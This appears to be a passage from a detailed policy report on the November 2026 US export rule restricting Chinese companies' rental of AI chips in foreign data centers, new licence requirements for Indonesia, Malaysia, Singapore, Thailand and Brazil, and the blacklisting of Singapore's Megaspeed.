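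Restricting rentals would also cost American companies and their foreign customers money. Data centers in Southeast Asia would have to investigate their tenants and turn some away, and might buy Chinese chips to avoid this. For now, China has few AI chips to spare for export, which gives the United States some time. But unlimited renting weakens the controls on sales. BIS limited how many H200s each Chinese company could buy, while King found no limit on how many of the more powerful Blackwells a company could rent. A Chinese company with access to Blackwells in Malaysia has less need for H200s, and Beijing has less reason to make concessions to get H200s.

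Renting out a given chip is still safer than selling it, provided that the operator knows its customers and the United States can find out who they are. Before November 2026, American rules rarely required either. Chinese companies got most of the benefit of owning the chips, with little of the American oversight that was supposed to make renting safer.

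## The November 2026 rule on remote access

On November 19, 2026, BIS extended its chip controls to data centers that rent computing to companies from arms-embargoed countries. The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips if the sender knows they are for a data center that will provide these companies with more than 12 million TPP. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

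The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had released the text three days earlier as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, so the terms could still change. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The officials who answer exporters' questions about the rule may therefore not have chosen its wording.

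### Which data centers the rule covers

Section 744.24 uses the embargo list to identify a data center's customers, and the data center can be in Malaysia, Japan or Norway. Some press coverage instead described the rule as a control on data centers inside embargoed countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that it restricts shipments to data centers "in countries under U.S. arms embargoes." A rule limited to those countries would have changed very little, because BIS had reviewed license applications for AI chips going there under a presumption of denial since 2023.

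The rule's threshold is low, but it applies to the computing that a data center provides to companies from listed countries, not to the size of the data center. An operator with 50,000 chips could rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence under this section if all its other customers came from unlisted countries. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) therefore overstates the rule when it says that the low threshold covers almost any AI data center.

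The rule applies to customers from all 21 D:5 countries, so it would cover a telecoms company from Burma or a bank from Zimbabwe. However, all the known rentals on this scale are by Chinese customers, and Treasury embargoes already made it hard for companies from Iran or Cuba to rent.

### A licence for chips rather than cloud services

The rule restricts what companies can do with the chips, rather than requiring a licence for cloud computing itself. In 2009, BIS concluded that renting out computing was a service outside the EAR, and the bill that would let it regulate the service directly is still before Congress. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

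This works because the EAR define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country. If a Japanese operator buys 1,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later wants to rent them to Tencent, it needs a licence for the change of use, even though the chips never leave their racks. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies to whoever has the chips at the time, even if they had no part in the original sale. An operator that buys used servers from another data center has the same duty.

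If Tencent had already signed up when the servers were on their way to Japan, the exporter would need the licence. An exporter is responsible for what it knows at the time of the sale, and under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. A server maker that ignores a press release about its buyer's new Chinese tenant could therefore be liable. One that checks carefully and finds no such tenant has complied, and the operator becomes responsible for later changes.

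The table applies the rule to several cases. The data centers are in Japan unless stated otherwise, because the November rule also added a separate licence requirement for shipments to five other countries.

| Case | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A server maker ships 1,000 H100s to an operator that has promised them to a Chinese company | Yes, before shipping |
| An operator switches 1,000 H100s it already owns from Japanese customers to a Chinese company | Yes, before the switch |
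| The operator rents only 500 H100s to Chinese companies | No |
| A Chinese company uses the 1,000 H100s exclusively to recommend products to shoppers | No, but reporting requirements apply |
| A Chinese company has been renting 1,000 H100s since 2025 | Yes, by February 17, 2027, to continue |
| An operator in Virginia buys 1,000 H100s from Nvidia and rents them to a Chinese company | No |

The Virginia operator does not need a licence because its chips never leave the United States, so the rule gives Chinese companies a reason to rent there.

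Section 744.24 covers chips under entry 3A090, servers under 4A090, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It also has no minimum for American content. The EAR's usual "de minimis" rule can exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value, generally 25% or less. According to Morrison Foerster, a company cannot use this exemption if anyone in the supply chain knows the product is for a data center covered by Section 744.24. Losing the exemption makes little difference for an ordinary AI server, because the chips account for most of its price. It could matter more for a prefabricated data center built abroad, in which the chips are one component among many.

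### Licence decisions and the exemption for recommender systems

BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. Under the stricter headquarters test, it presumes it will deny an application to sell chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary. A seller will probably not get a licence to sell 1,000 H100s to Tencent's Japanese subsidiary, but if a Japanese operator applies to rent the subsidiary the same chips, BIS will consider the application on its merits. The difference makes some sense, because an independent operator can cut off a tenant. But operators can learn little about their chances from the review policy, and they have to decide whether to sign contracts before BIS has a record of decisions.

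The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems," the software that chooses which products an online store displays or which videos appear in a social media feed. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba also use much of their computing outside China for these systems, so without the exemption the rule would have disrupted ordinary shopping and video apps in many countries.

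A data center can use the exemption only if the customer's access is exclusively for recommender systems, and the exemption carries reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). But the same chips can switch between recommending videos and training a language model. An operator relying on the exemption would have to start monitoring its customers or trust their promises, and a false promise would be hard to detect from outside. Recommender systems have also come to use some of the same methods as language models, which makes the two harder to tell apart by their pattern of activity.

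### How many chips make 12 million TPP

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and the B200 has one of about 36,000 (4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, multiplied by 8). Dividing the threshold by each figure gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, so 758 H100s exceed the threshold

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3, so 334 B200s exceed it

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so its limit is also 757 chips. The limit for the older A100, which has a TPP of 4,992, is 2,403 chips. AI servers usually hold eight chips, so a customer would reach the threshold with 95 H100 servers or 42 B200 servers. Indosat paid about $100 million for the 2,304 Blackwell chips it installed in Jakarta, or roughly $43,000 each. At that price, 334 chips would cost about $14.5 million, a small sum for a commercial AI data center.

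All the large rentals that journalists have reported are far above the threshold. The table assumes that every Blackwell chip has a TPP of 36,000.

| Customer and location | Chips | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

These were mostly dedicated rentals, in which a customer reserves particular machines, so the chips are easy to count. An ordinary cloud customer shares a pool of chips with others and may use 200 on most days and 2,000 before a deadline. The operator must then decide whether to count the most chips the customer could use or the number it usually uses.

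It also matters whether the threshold applies to each customer separately. In the same paragraph of the rule's introduction, BIS refers both to computing provided to "an entity" and to computing provided to "companies." If an operator rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each rental is 6.3 million TPP, but together they come to 12.7 million. The cautious reading is to add up the TPP provided to all customers from Macau and the D:5 countries, because the threshold is for "aggregate" TPP. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and the method of adding up access.

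### What a company could train below the threshold

Most AI training uses 16-bit operations for at least part of the work. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so large training runs often achieve around 40% of the theoretical speed. That leaves about 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second.

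There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so a customer just under the threshold could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a language model at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). The customer could therefore train a model with 140 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens:

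6 × 140 billion × 2.8 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

A real training run gives a similar result. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which are about as powerful as H100s. With 757 chips, that would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. The figure excludes earlier experiments, which can use a lot of computing. V3 was among the best openly available models of its time, though the leading models of late 2026 are far ahead of it.

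*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule once controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS used that threshold to identify the models that worried it most. At the rate calculated above, reaching it would take more than 10 years. Training with 8-bit operations could at best halve that time.

The threshold should therefore keep a company from training a frontier model in a single rented data center, which is BIS's main stated aim. But a company could still use 757 H100s to adapt someone else's published model, or to run a finished one for many users. Many of the military uses that BIS cites as reasons for the rule, such as planning cyberattacks or designing weapons, may need only a capable existing model and some additional training.

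TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't account for how long a rental lasts. A customer renting 700 H100s for three years gets more computing than one renting 7,000 for three months, but only the second customer's provider needs a licence. A threshold on total operations would better reflect how much training a customer can do, but exporters can apply the current one before a chip leaves the factory.

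### Splitting demand among providers

A customer can try to stay below the threshold by renting from several data centers at once. BIS addresses the simplest version of this by counting access across "linked data centers" as if they were one. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system.

Suppose an AI company in Shenzhen wants to rent 3,000 H100s, which total 47.5 million TPP, about four times the threshold. If it rents 750 chips at each of four sites that one cloud company runs as a single system, the cloud company has to count them together and needs a licence. If it rents 750 chips from each of four unrelated companies whose sites are not connected, each company provides about 11.9 million TPP and none appears to need a licence, even though the customer has the same number of chips.

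This arrangement works well for independent jobs. The company could run its chatbot at two of the sites, test new ideas at a third and generate training data at the fourth. A single large training run is harder to split because the chips normally have to exchange results many times a minute. Researchers have found ways to reduce this traffic. A Google DeepMind team reported in 2023 that eight groups of chips could train a small language model together while communicating about 500 times less than usual. The method is harder to use for bigger models, but the obstacle is technical and may shrink.

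The four sites might count as linked data centers if the Shenzhen company used its own software to train one model across them. They would be sharing work through digital links, but they might not be balancing workloads or replicating data in the way the definition describes. Even if they did count, an operator would need a licence only if it knew about the connection. It would see one customer with 750 chips and a lot of network traffic. The other three contracts would be with other operators, and no government keeps a register of who rents AI chips.

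The EAR prohibit transactions intended to evade the controls, and BIS could argue that dividing one training run among four providers is evasion. The argument would be weaker if the customer chose four smaller contracts so that its providers would not have to apply for licences. Companies are normally free to stay below a published threshold, as Nvidia did when it designed chips for China.

Splitting chips among data centers is harder for large customers. To keep 15,000 B200s below the threshold, Tencent would have to spread them over at least 46 unlinked data centers, and ByteDance would need at least 109 for its 36,000. All the computing that Chinese companies rented abroad, which Zakaria estimates at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, would fill more than 1,300 data centers to just below the limit. Splitting is therefore most useful to smaller AI developers and to organizations with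 a particular military or intelligence project, whose computing needs may be modest.

Splitting a rental among subsidiaries is less likely to work. If two ByteDance subsidiaries each rent 500 H100s from the same operator, they have the same ultimate parent, and their combined 15.8 million TPP is over the threshold. Using a reseller should not help either, because the rule covers "direct or indirect access." If a Singapore company rents 1,000 chips and passes them on to ByteDance, the data center's operator needs a licence once it knows this. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating their Chinese customers from the rest, because this would make it clearer which chips fall under the rule.

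### Services that were already running

A data center that was already providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from listed countries has until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain the licence it needs to continue. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

The penalty for a data center that misses the February deadline, as quoted by Morrison Foerster, is to "face future export restrictions." A company that breaks export rules usually risks fines or prosecution. Here BIS appears to be threatening an operator's supply of new chips instead, perhaps because an operator that keeps serving an existing customer does not export or transfer anything, so BIS would have trouble identifying the transaction that broke the rules. An operator that wants to expand could hardly ignore this threat, but one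 that has enough chips and a long, profitable contract might be tempted to.

BIS and some lawyers also disagree about whether these arrangements were legal before the new control. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls," chiefly the headquarters test. If that test already covered chips that a data center bought to rent to a Chinese company, some earlier deals, perhaps including the one in Jakarta, needed a licence. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

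The structure of the new rule supports the lawyers' reading. If the headquarters test already covered chips for rent, it did so from the first chip and with a presumption of denial. Section 744.24, which added a threshold of 12 million TPP and a more favorable review policy, would then have loosened the controls, the opposite of what BIS intended. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 also gave operators good reason to think rentals were lawful. BIS's case would be strongest if the tenant chose the hardware, paid for it in advance and had sole use of it, so that the data center was little more than a buyer acting on the tenant's behalf.

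Applying for a licence is risky for existing operators because they have to tell BIS about their Chinese customers and how they obtained the chips those customers use. If BIS then decides that the original shipment was illegal, the exporter could face penalties, and the EAR's ban on servicing illegally exported items could apply to the data center. BIS's May 2026 allowance for existing data centers gives operators some protection for now.

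### Chip foundries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own AI chips made abroad. Morrison Foerster explains that, for designers BIS has not approved or authorized, the agency has removed some of the ways to overcome the Foundry Due Diligence Rule's presumption. The effect depends on where the designer or its parent is based. The change also applies to companies that package and test chips.

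TSMC responded by suspending some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steering the designers toward its 28- and 40-nanometer processes, which are more than a decade old, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Rewriting the presumptions also makes it harder to argue that they lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, as Warren and Khan had warned.

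The rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It removes the worldwide licence requirement for the best chips, several licence exceptions, and entry 4E091, the control on model weights that BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced. BIS kept one exception from the old rule, License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, for companies that make AI chips and related equipment. The rescission helps exporters, who no longer have to work out which parts of an unenforced regulation still apply.

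### Reactions from industry and analysts

American supporters of tighter controls welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it an important step toward closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

Chinese companies expected the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models, Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Alibaba said its data center expansion abroad might suffer. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told Chan that Chinese AI companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's most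 advanced chips. In October, before BIS announced the rule, the American think tank Institute for Progress estimated that overseas data centers could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Zakaria had put the share slightly higher for 2026.

Lau has an interest in persuading Washington and Beijing that the rule is costly, but Tencent is also changing its plans. According to AsiaOne, the company had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is now considering giving Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money toward Chinese chips, including ones they design themselves. None of the three has settled on an amount, and Chinese factories cannot make enough chips for the extra demand.

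Smaller developers may have less room to adjust. AsiaOne also relays reports that Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model and that Moonshot AI feared major releases would each take more than a year, up from six months. Because existing services can continue until February, the rule cannot yet have forced either company to give up chips it was already renting. Providers may have become reluctant to sign new contracts, or the companies may also have been running late for other reasons.

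Lenders reacted before regulators had enforced anything. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, says banks and funds delayed or looked more closely at four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion for Asian data centers with Chinese customers. No lender is known to have cancelled a deal. A data center loan may take many years to repay, and a bank that relies on ByteDance's rent has to consider the risk that BIS refuses the licence. Lenders may therefore discourage new rentals more effectively than the threat of penalties, at least until BIS starts deciding applications.

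Supporters and critics disagree most about the longer term. If Chinese companies spend their Nvidia budgets on chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, they will help those suppliers improve. Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips eventually. But the November rule also limits what Chinese designers can order from TSMC and Samsung, and China's largest foundry, SMIC, has had trouble expanding. For the next year or two, Chinese companies will probably have less computing power, whatever they are willing to pay. AsiaOne's sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, which fits a supply shortage better than a quick switch to Chinese chips.

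### China's warning and the wait for guidance

China's Foreign Ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its complaint about jurisdiction is that Washington is regulating business between Chinese companies and data centers in third countries. The United States claims jurisdiction because the chips contain American technology, and that reasoning applies equally to data centers in Tokyo and Kuala Lumpur.

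The Commerce Ministry went further and threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. The ministry also accused Washington of departing from an understanding between the two countries' leaders. Restrictions on rare earths are the obvious candidate for a countermeasure, since China imposed them in response to the Affiliates Rule in 2025. The mutual suspension that ended that dispute runs only until January 10, 2027, five weeks before existing data centers need their licences. Negotiators could therefore end up discussing the two disputes together.

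BIS does not appear to have published guidance on section 744.24 by early December. Operators still have to decide for themselves how to add up customers, when data centers count as linked and how to prove that a customer runs only a recommender system. AsiaOne reported on December 2 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were waiting to see how aggressively Washington would enforce the rule before deciding how much of their spending to move.

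## New licence requirements for five countries at risk of diversion

Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. None of the five is under an American arms embargo, and Singapore belongs to A:6, one of the EAR's two trusted groups. BIS chose them because of the risk of diversion, in which chips sold to a buyer there end up with a user or in a country for which the seller would have needed a licence.

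Until then, a server maker could ship to a Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur without asking BIS. If that company resold the servers to China, it broke American law, but officials might find out only after the servers had gone. BIS now reviews the buyer before the servers ship. The requirement also applies to transfers within each country, so a data center in Johor needs a licence to sell its used servers to a company in Penang.

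### The evidence for each country

BIS calls the risk of diversion "higher-than-normal" in one part of the rule and "unacceptable" in another. It does not give the evidence for each country, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. Other public evidence is much stronger for some of the five than for others.

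| Country | Public signs of risk | Type of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | US suspicions about Megaspeed; fraud charges in 2025 over AI servers | Smuggling |
| Malaysia | Servers in the Singapore fraud case went there; Malaysia is looking into alleged re-exports | Smuggling |
| Indonesia | INF Tech's use of 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta | Renting |
| Thailand | US officials were drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand in mid-2025 | Official suspicion of smuggling |
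| Brazil | TikTok's plans for a very large data center in the state of Ceará | Use by a Chinese company |

The Indonesian and Brazilian examples are not diversion. The chips in Jakarta stayed where Nvidia's customer said they would, and a data center for TikTok would operate openly. The new control on data centers that serve Chinese companies already covers such cases in every foreign country, so they do not explain why BIS also needed a licence requirement for everyone else in Indonesia and Brazil. BIS may have intelligence about smuggling that it cannot publish, but without seeing it, a Brazilian company cannot tell what its government would have to change to get Brazil off the list.

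Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue is often used against it, but the figure is misleading because it records where customers were billed. Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue in the year to January 2025, or about $24 billion, a large sum for a country of six million people. Less than 2% of revenue came from products shipped there, because many multinational companies pay through an office in Singapore for servers they install elsewhere. Central billing can help a smuggler disguise a deal, but most of the $24 billion probably reflects ordinary accounting.

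### The exclusion for American companies

The requirement does not apply to chips for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the company must be the final recipient or user of the chips, and whoever exports, reexports or transfers them must report the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this report an "exclusion note" and has posted instructions for it online, along with frequently asked questions about the rule. BIS warns that the instructions may change.

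A server maker can ship 5,000 Blackwell chips to a Google data center in Malaysia after filing a report, but it needs a licence to sell the same chips to a Malaysian telecoms company. It also needs a licence to sell to the Singapore branch of a French or Japanese cloud company, even though France and Japan are close allies. BIS can punish an American company more easily because its executives and assets are within reach of American courts. Exempting American cloud companies from the licence requirement also gives them an advantage over local competitors.

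American companies are exempt only from the licence required for the destination. Oracle, for instance, could bring chips into Johor under the exclusion, but would still need a licence to provide ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP. The Jakarta deal would now need a licence on both grounds, because Indosat is an Indonesian company and INF Tech's share of the computing is well over that threshold.

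One weakness of the exclusion is that it depends on where a company has its headquarters, regardless of who its minority shareholders are. Aivres, the California server maker in the Jakarta deal, could not have used it to sell to Indosat, because Indosat was the final recipient. If Aivres had kept the servers and run them in Jakarta itself, it might have qualified, even though Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese company, holds a stake in its parent. BIS would still have received a report of that shipment.

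### Adding countries and punishing governments

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Group D:5 follows the State Department's decisions about weapons, but Commerce can add a country to this list because of chips alone.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and lists measures it might take.

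| Threatened measure | Who would feel it |
|---|---|
| Import restrictions | Companies that sell to the United States, including many with no connection to AI |
| New licence requirements for advanced chips | Every buyer of AI chips in the country, apart from any that BIS excludes |
| A lower status in the export control system | Buyers of other controlled goods, who could lose standing permissions |
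| Entity List designations | The foreign companies and people involved in the evasion |
| Temporary export prohibitions | The same companies and people, for a limited time |

Import restrictions are the most serious of these for the Southeast Asian countries, which sell large amounts of electronics to the United States. The 25% tariff on chips such as the H200, introduced in January 2026, was already imposed under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. A lower status would matter most to Singapore, the only one of the five in A:5 or A:6. The threat of new chip licence requirements is aimed mainly at countries not yet on the list, since the five already face them.

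BIS does not say in its summary of the rule what counts as tolerating evasion. A government might ignore smuggling because local companies profit from it, or it might have no law that lets it stop a shipment. Import restrictions would be a harsh response to the second problem, which a new law could fix.

### Compared with the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule treated all five countries alike, as part of a much larger group. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes the rule's licensing requirements as global, but in practice they divided the world into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies, whose companies could get chips with few limits. The bottom tier was Macau and the D:5 countries. The middle tier was every other country, including Singapore, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and Poland.

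| | AI Diffusion Rule, middle tier | November 2026 rule, five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | More than 100 | 5, in addition to Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 |
| National limit | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | No fixed quota |
| Small orders | Up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer a year without a licence | Licence needed |
| Large American cloud companies | Could get one authorization for many sites, with no more than 7% of their AI computing in any one middle-tier country | No destination licence if the seller reports the shipment |

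An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the national limit came to about 50,000 H100s and the allowance for small orders to about 1,700. Chips that a cloud company installed under its own authorization did not count toward the national limit. The limit would still have been tight for Malaysia, where ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s. Those chips total about 1.3 billion TPP, more than one and a half times the country's three-year allocation.

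The new rule covers far fewer countries than the AI Diffusion Rule. It also avoids some of the protests from industry and allied governments that preceded the decision not to enforce the earlier rule, as Morrison Foerster recounts. But the new rule is stricter for small buyers in the five countries. A Thai university that wanted 100 H100s could have used the old rule's allowance for small orders, but now the seller has to apply for a licence.

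Having no quotas gives BIS more flexibility but makes supply less predictable for buyers. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a government could look up how many chips its companies could expect. Now the number depends on how BIS handles each application. If BIS presumes approval for Malaysian buyers, as it does for most Vietnamese ones, the licence requirement will mostly mean a delay and a background check. Long delays or frequent refusals would make it more restrictive than the quotas were.

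### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has a lot at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). That total overstates the amount the rule puts at risk, because it includes projects unrelated to AI chips or Chinese customers.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18, the day before the rule took effect, that data centers should comply with it. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that his ministry was seeking clarification from Washington, looking into alleged re-exports, and planning to notify 117 approved data center projects once it officially received the requirements. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for more guidance and support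 for affected companies.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips American companies produce in Malaysia go only to the United States. But he said it would not let anyone stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

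Anwar's remarks do not match the November rule very well. The rule controls AI chips entering Malaysia or being transferred within it, whereas he was talking about where factories send their products. He may have been describing a separate demand in trade talks, or describing the rule loosely. Either way, his red line does not directly conflict with the licence requirement, which leaves Chinese companies free to build factories in Malaysia. An American request to keep Chinese tenants out of Malaysian data centers would be harder for him to deal with, and he did not say how he would respond to one.

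On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry also began requiring its own permit for exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of American origin. It relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods not on Malaysia's control list. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse the goods.

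The permit gives Malaysian customs officers a basis in their own law for stopping servers at Port Klang, which American rules alone do not. But it applies only when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. The American rule covers a company that buys servers and transfers them to a Chinese-owned company within Malaysia, or rents them out, neither of which is an export.

### Law in Singapore and the other three countries

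Singapore's government responded on November 16 that the country is "a trusted international business hub" and that it does not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. It was also discussing the details of the rule with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

The government has long distinguished between cooperating with American export controls and enforcing them. It uses the Strategic Goods (Control) Act to enforce controls agreed in international groups, but says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral rules. The act's catch-all provision concerns weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, so it would rarely apply to a server for training a chatbot.

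Singapore can still prosecute people for giving false information about a shipment, which is an offence under customs law, or for fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. The case does not depend on American export rules being law in Singapore, because the alleged victims are the suppliers.

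Fraud law doesn't apply if the supplier knows where the servers are really going, because nobody has deceived it. The new licence requirement should help, because buyers will have to make more statements about themselves and their plans. Any false statement is evidence, and may also be a crime in one country or the other.

The laws of the other three countries are less suited to controlling AI chips. Thailand passed an act in 2019 to control trade in goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A 1995 Brazilian law covers sensitive goods, mainly those useful for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and missiles. Indonesia has no single law on dual-use exports, although it promised in a July 2025 trade framework to cooperate with the United States on export controls. None of the five countries belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

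### Whether the trade will move elsewhere

The main objection to listing transit countries is that smugglers can switch to unlisted ones. After Western countries restricted exports to Russia in 2022, European exports to Kyrgyzstan and other countries near Russia rose sharply, and some of the goods went on to Russia. Registering a company in a new country takes a few weeks and costs far less than a single AI server.

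AI chip exports to Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Burma already needed licences because those countries are in Group D:1. With four more Southeast Asian countries on the list, the Philippines is the only large economy in the region where a locally owned company can buy AI chips without a licence. Smugglers could also go farther away, to countries such as India or Mexico, or operate in a country such as Japan, which has so many data centers that one more order attracts no attention.

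Moving to another country has some disadvantages for smugglers. Malaysia is a good place for a front company because it has so many real data centers. A new company in Brunei that orders 2,000 AI servers should make any supplier suspicious, and a supplier that ignores the warning signs can be liable. Pushing smugglers toward less plausible locations is useful even if it does not stop them, provided that sellers and BIS pay attention.

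Large data centers are much harder to move than shell companies because they need land, power and fiber-optic cables. The requirement is therefore likely to affect the construction of new clusters more than smuggling. The builders, mostly lawful businesses, have to wait for BIS to decide on their licences while they pay for buildings and electricity connections, and they compete with American companies that do not have to wait. A Malaysian bank that only wants to use AI is less exposed because it can rent chips from an American cloud company nearby, but the local data center operator then loses the bank's business.

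Those operators could turn to Chinese suppliers. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes Southeast Asian countries as facing two dilemmas, over which power's technology to adopt and how to prevent the diversion of restricted chips. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy servers with Huawei's AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Chinese companies cannot yet make enough AI chips for their own market, so few buyers in the five countries could switch soon. More could switch as Chinese production grows, which would work against the Bureau of Industry and Security's stated aim of having the world adopt American technology.

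The case for a licence requirement is good in Singapore and Malaysia, where investigators have tracked actual servers and both governments have laws they can use alongside the requirement. It is weakest in Brazil, where the public evidence concerns a Chinese company's plans to use a data center openly. BIS could reduce the burden on lawful buyers by approving known operators for several shipments at once, or by restoring an allowance for small orders. An allowance of 1,700 chips per buyer would be too generous for a country with a smuggling problem, but reviewing a university's order for 100 is a poor use of a licensing officer's time.

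## The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether some of those chips reached China. On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS has not found that any diversion took place, and as of early December neither the United States nor Singapore had announced charges against Megaspeed.

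### Origins, owners and purchases

The company began in September 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese video game business. It took the name Megaspeed in March 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) traces the company's later owners. When the company changed its name, its shares passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is another name for Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed. In November 2023, a newly formed Singapore company called Swiftdata became Megaspeed's sole owner. Singapore's company registry lists one director for both companies, a Singaporean named Tan Yong Pong.

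Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons put the figure at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $4.6 billion would buy about 150,000 chips, or somewhat fewer because the total includes other server hardware.

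Much of the equipment appears to have gone to Malaysia. Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's three Malaysian subsidiaries, had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024. Megaspeed also has subsidiaries in Thailand, Indonesia, Australia and the United States.

### The Commerce and Justice investigations

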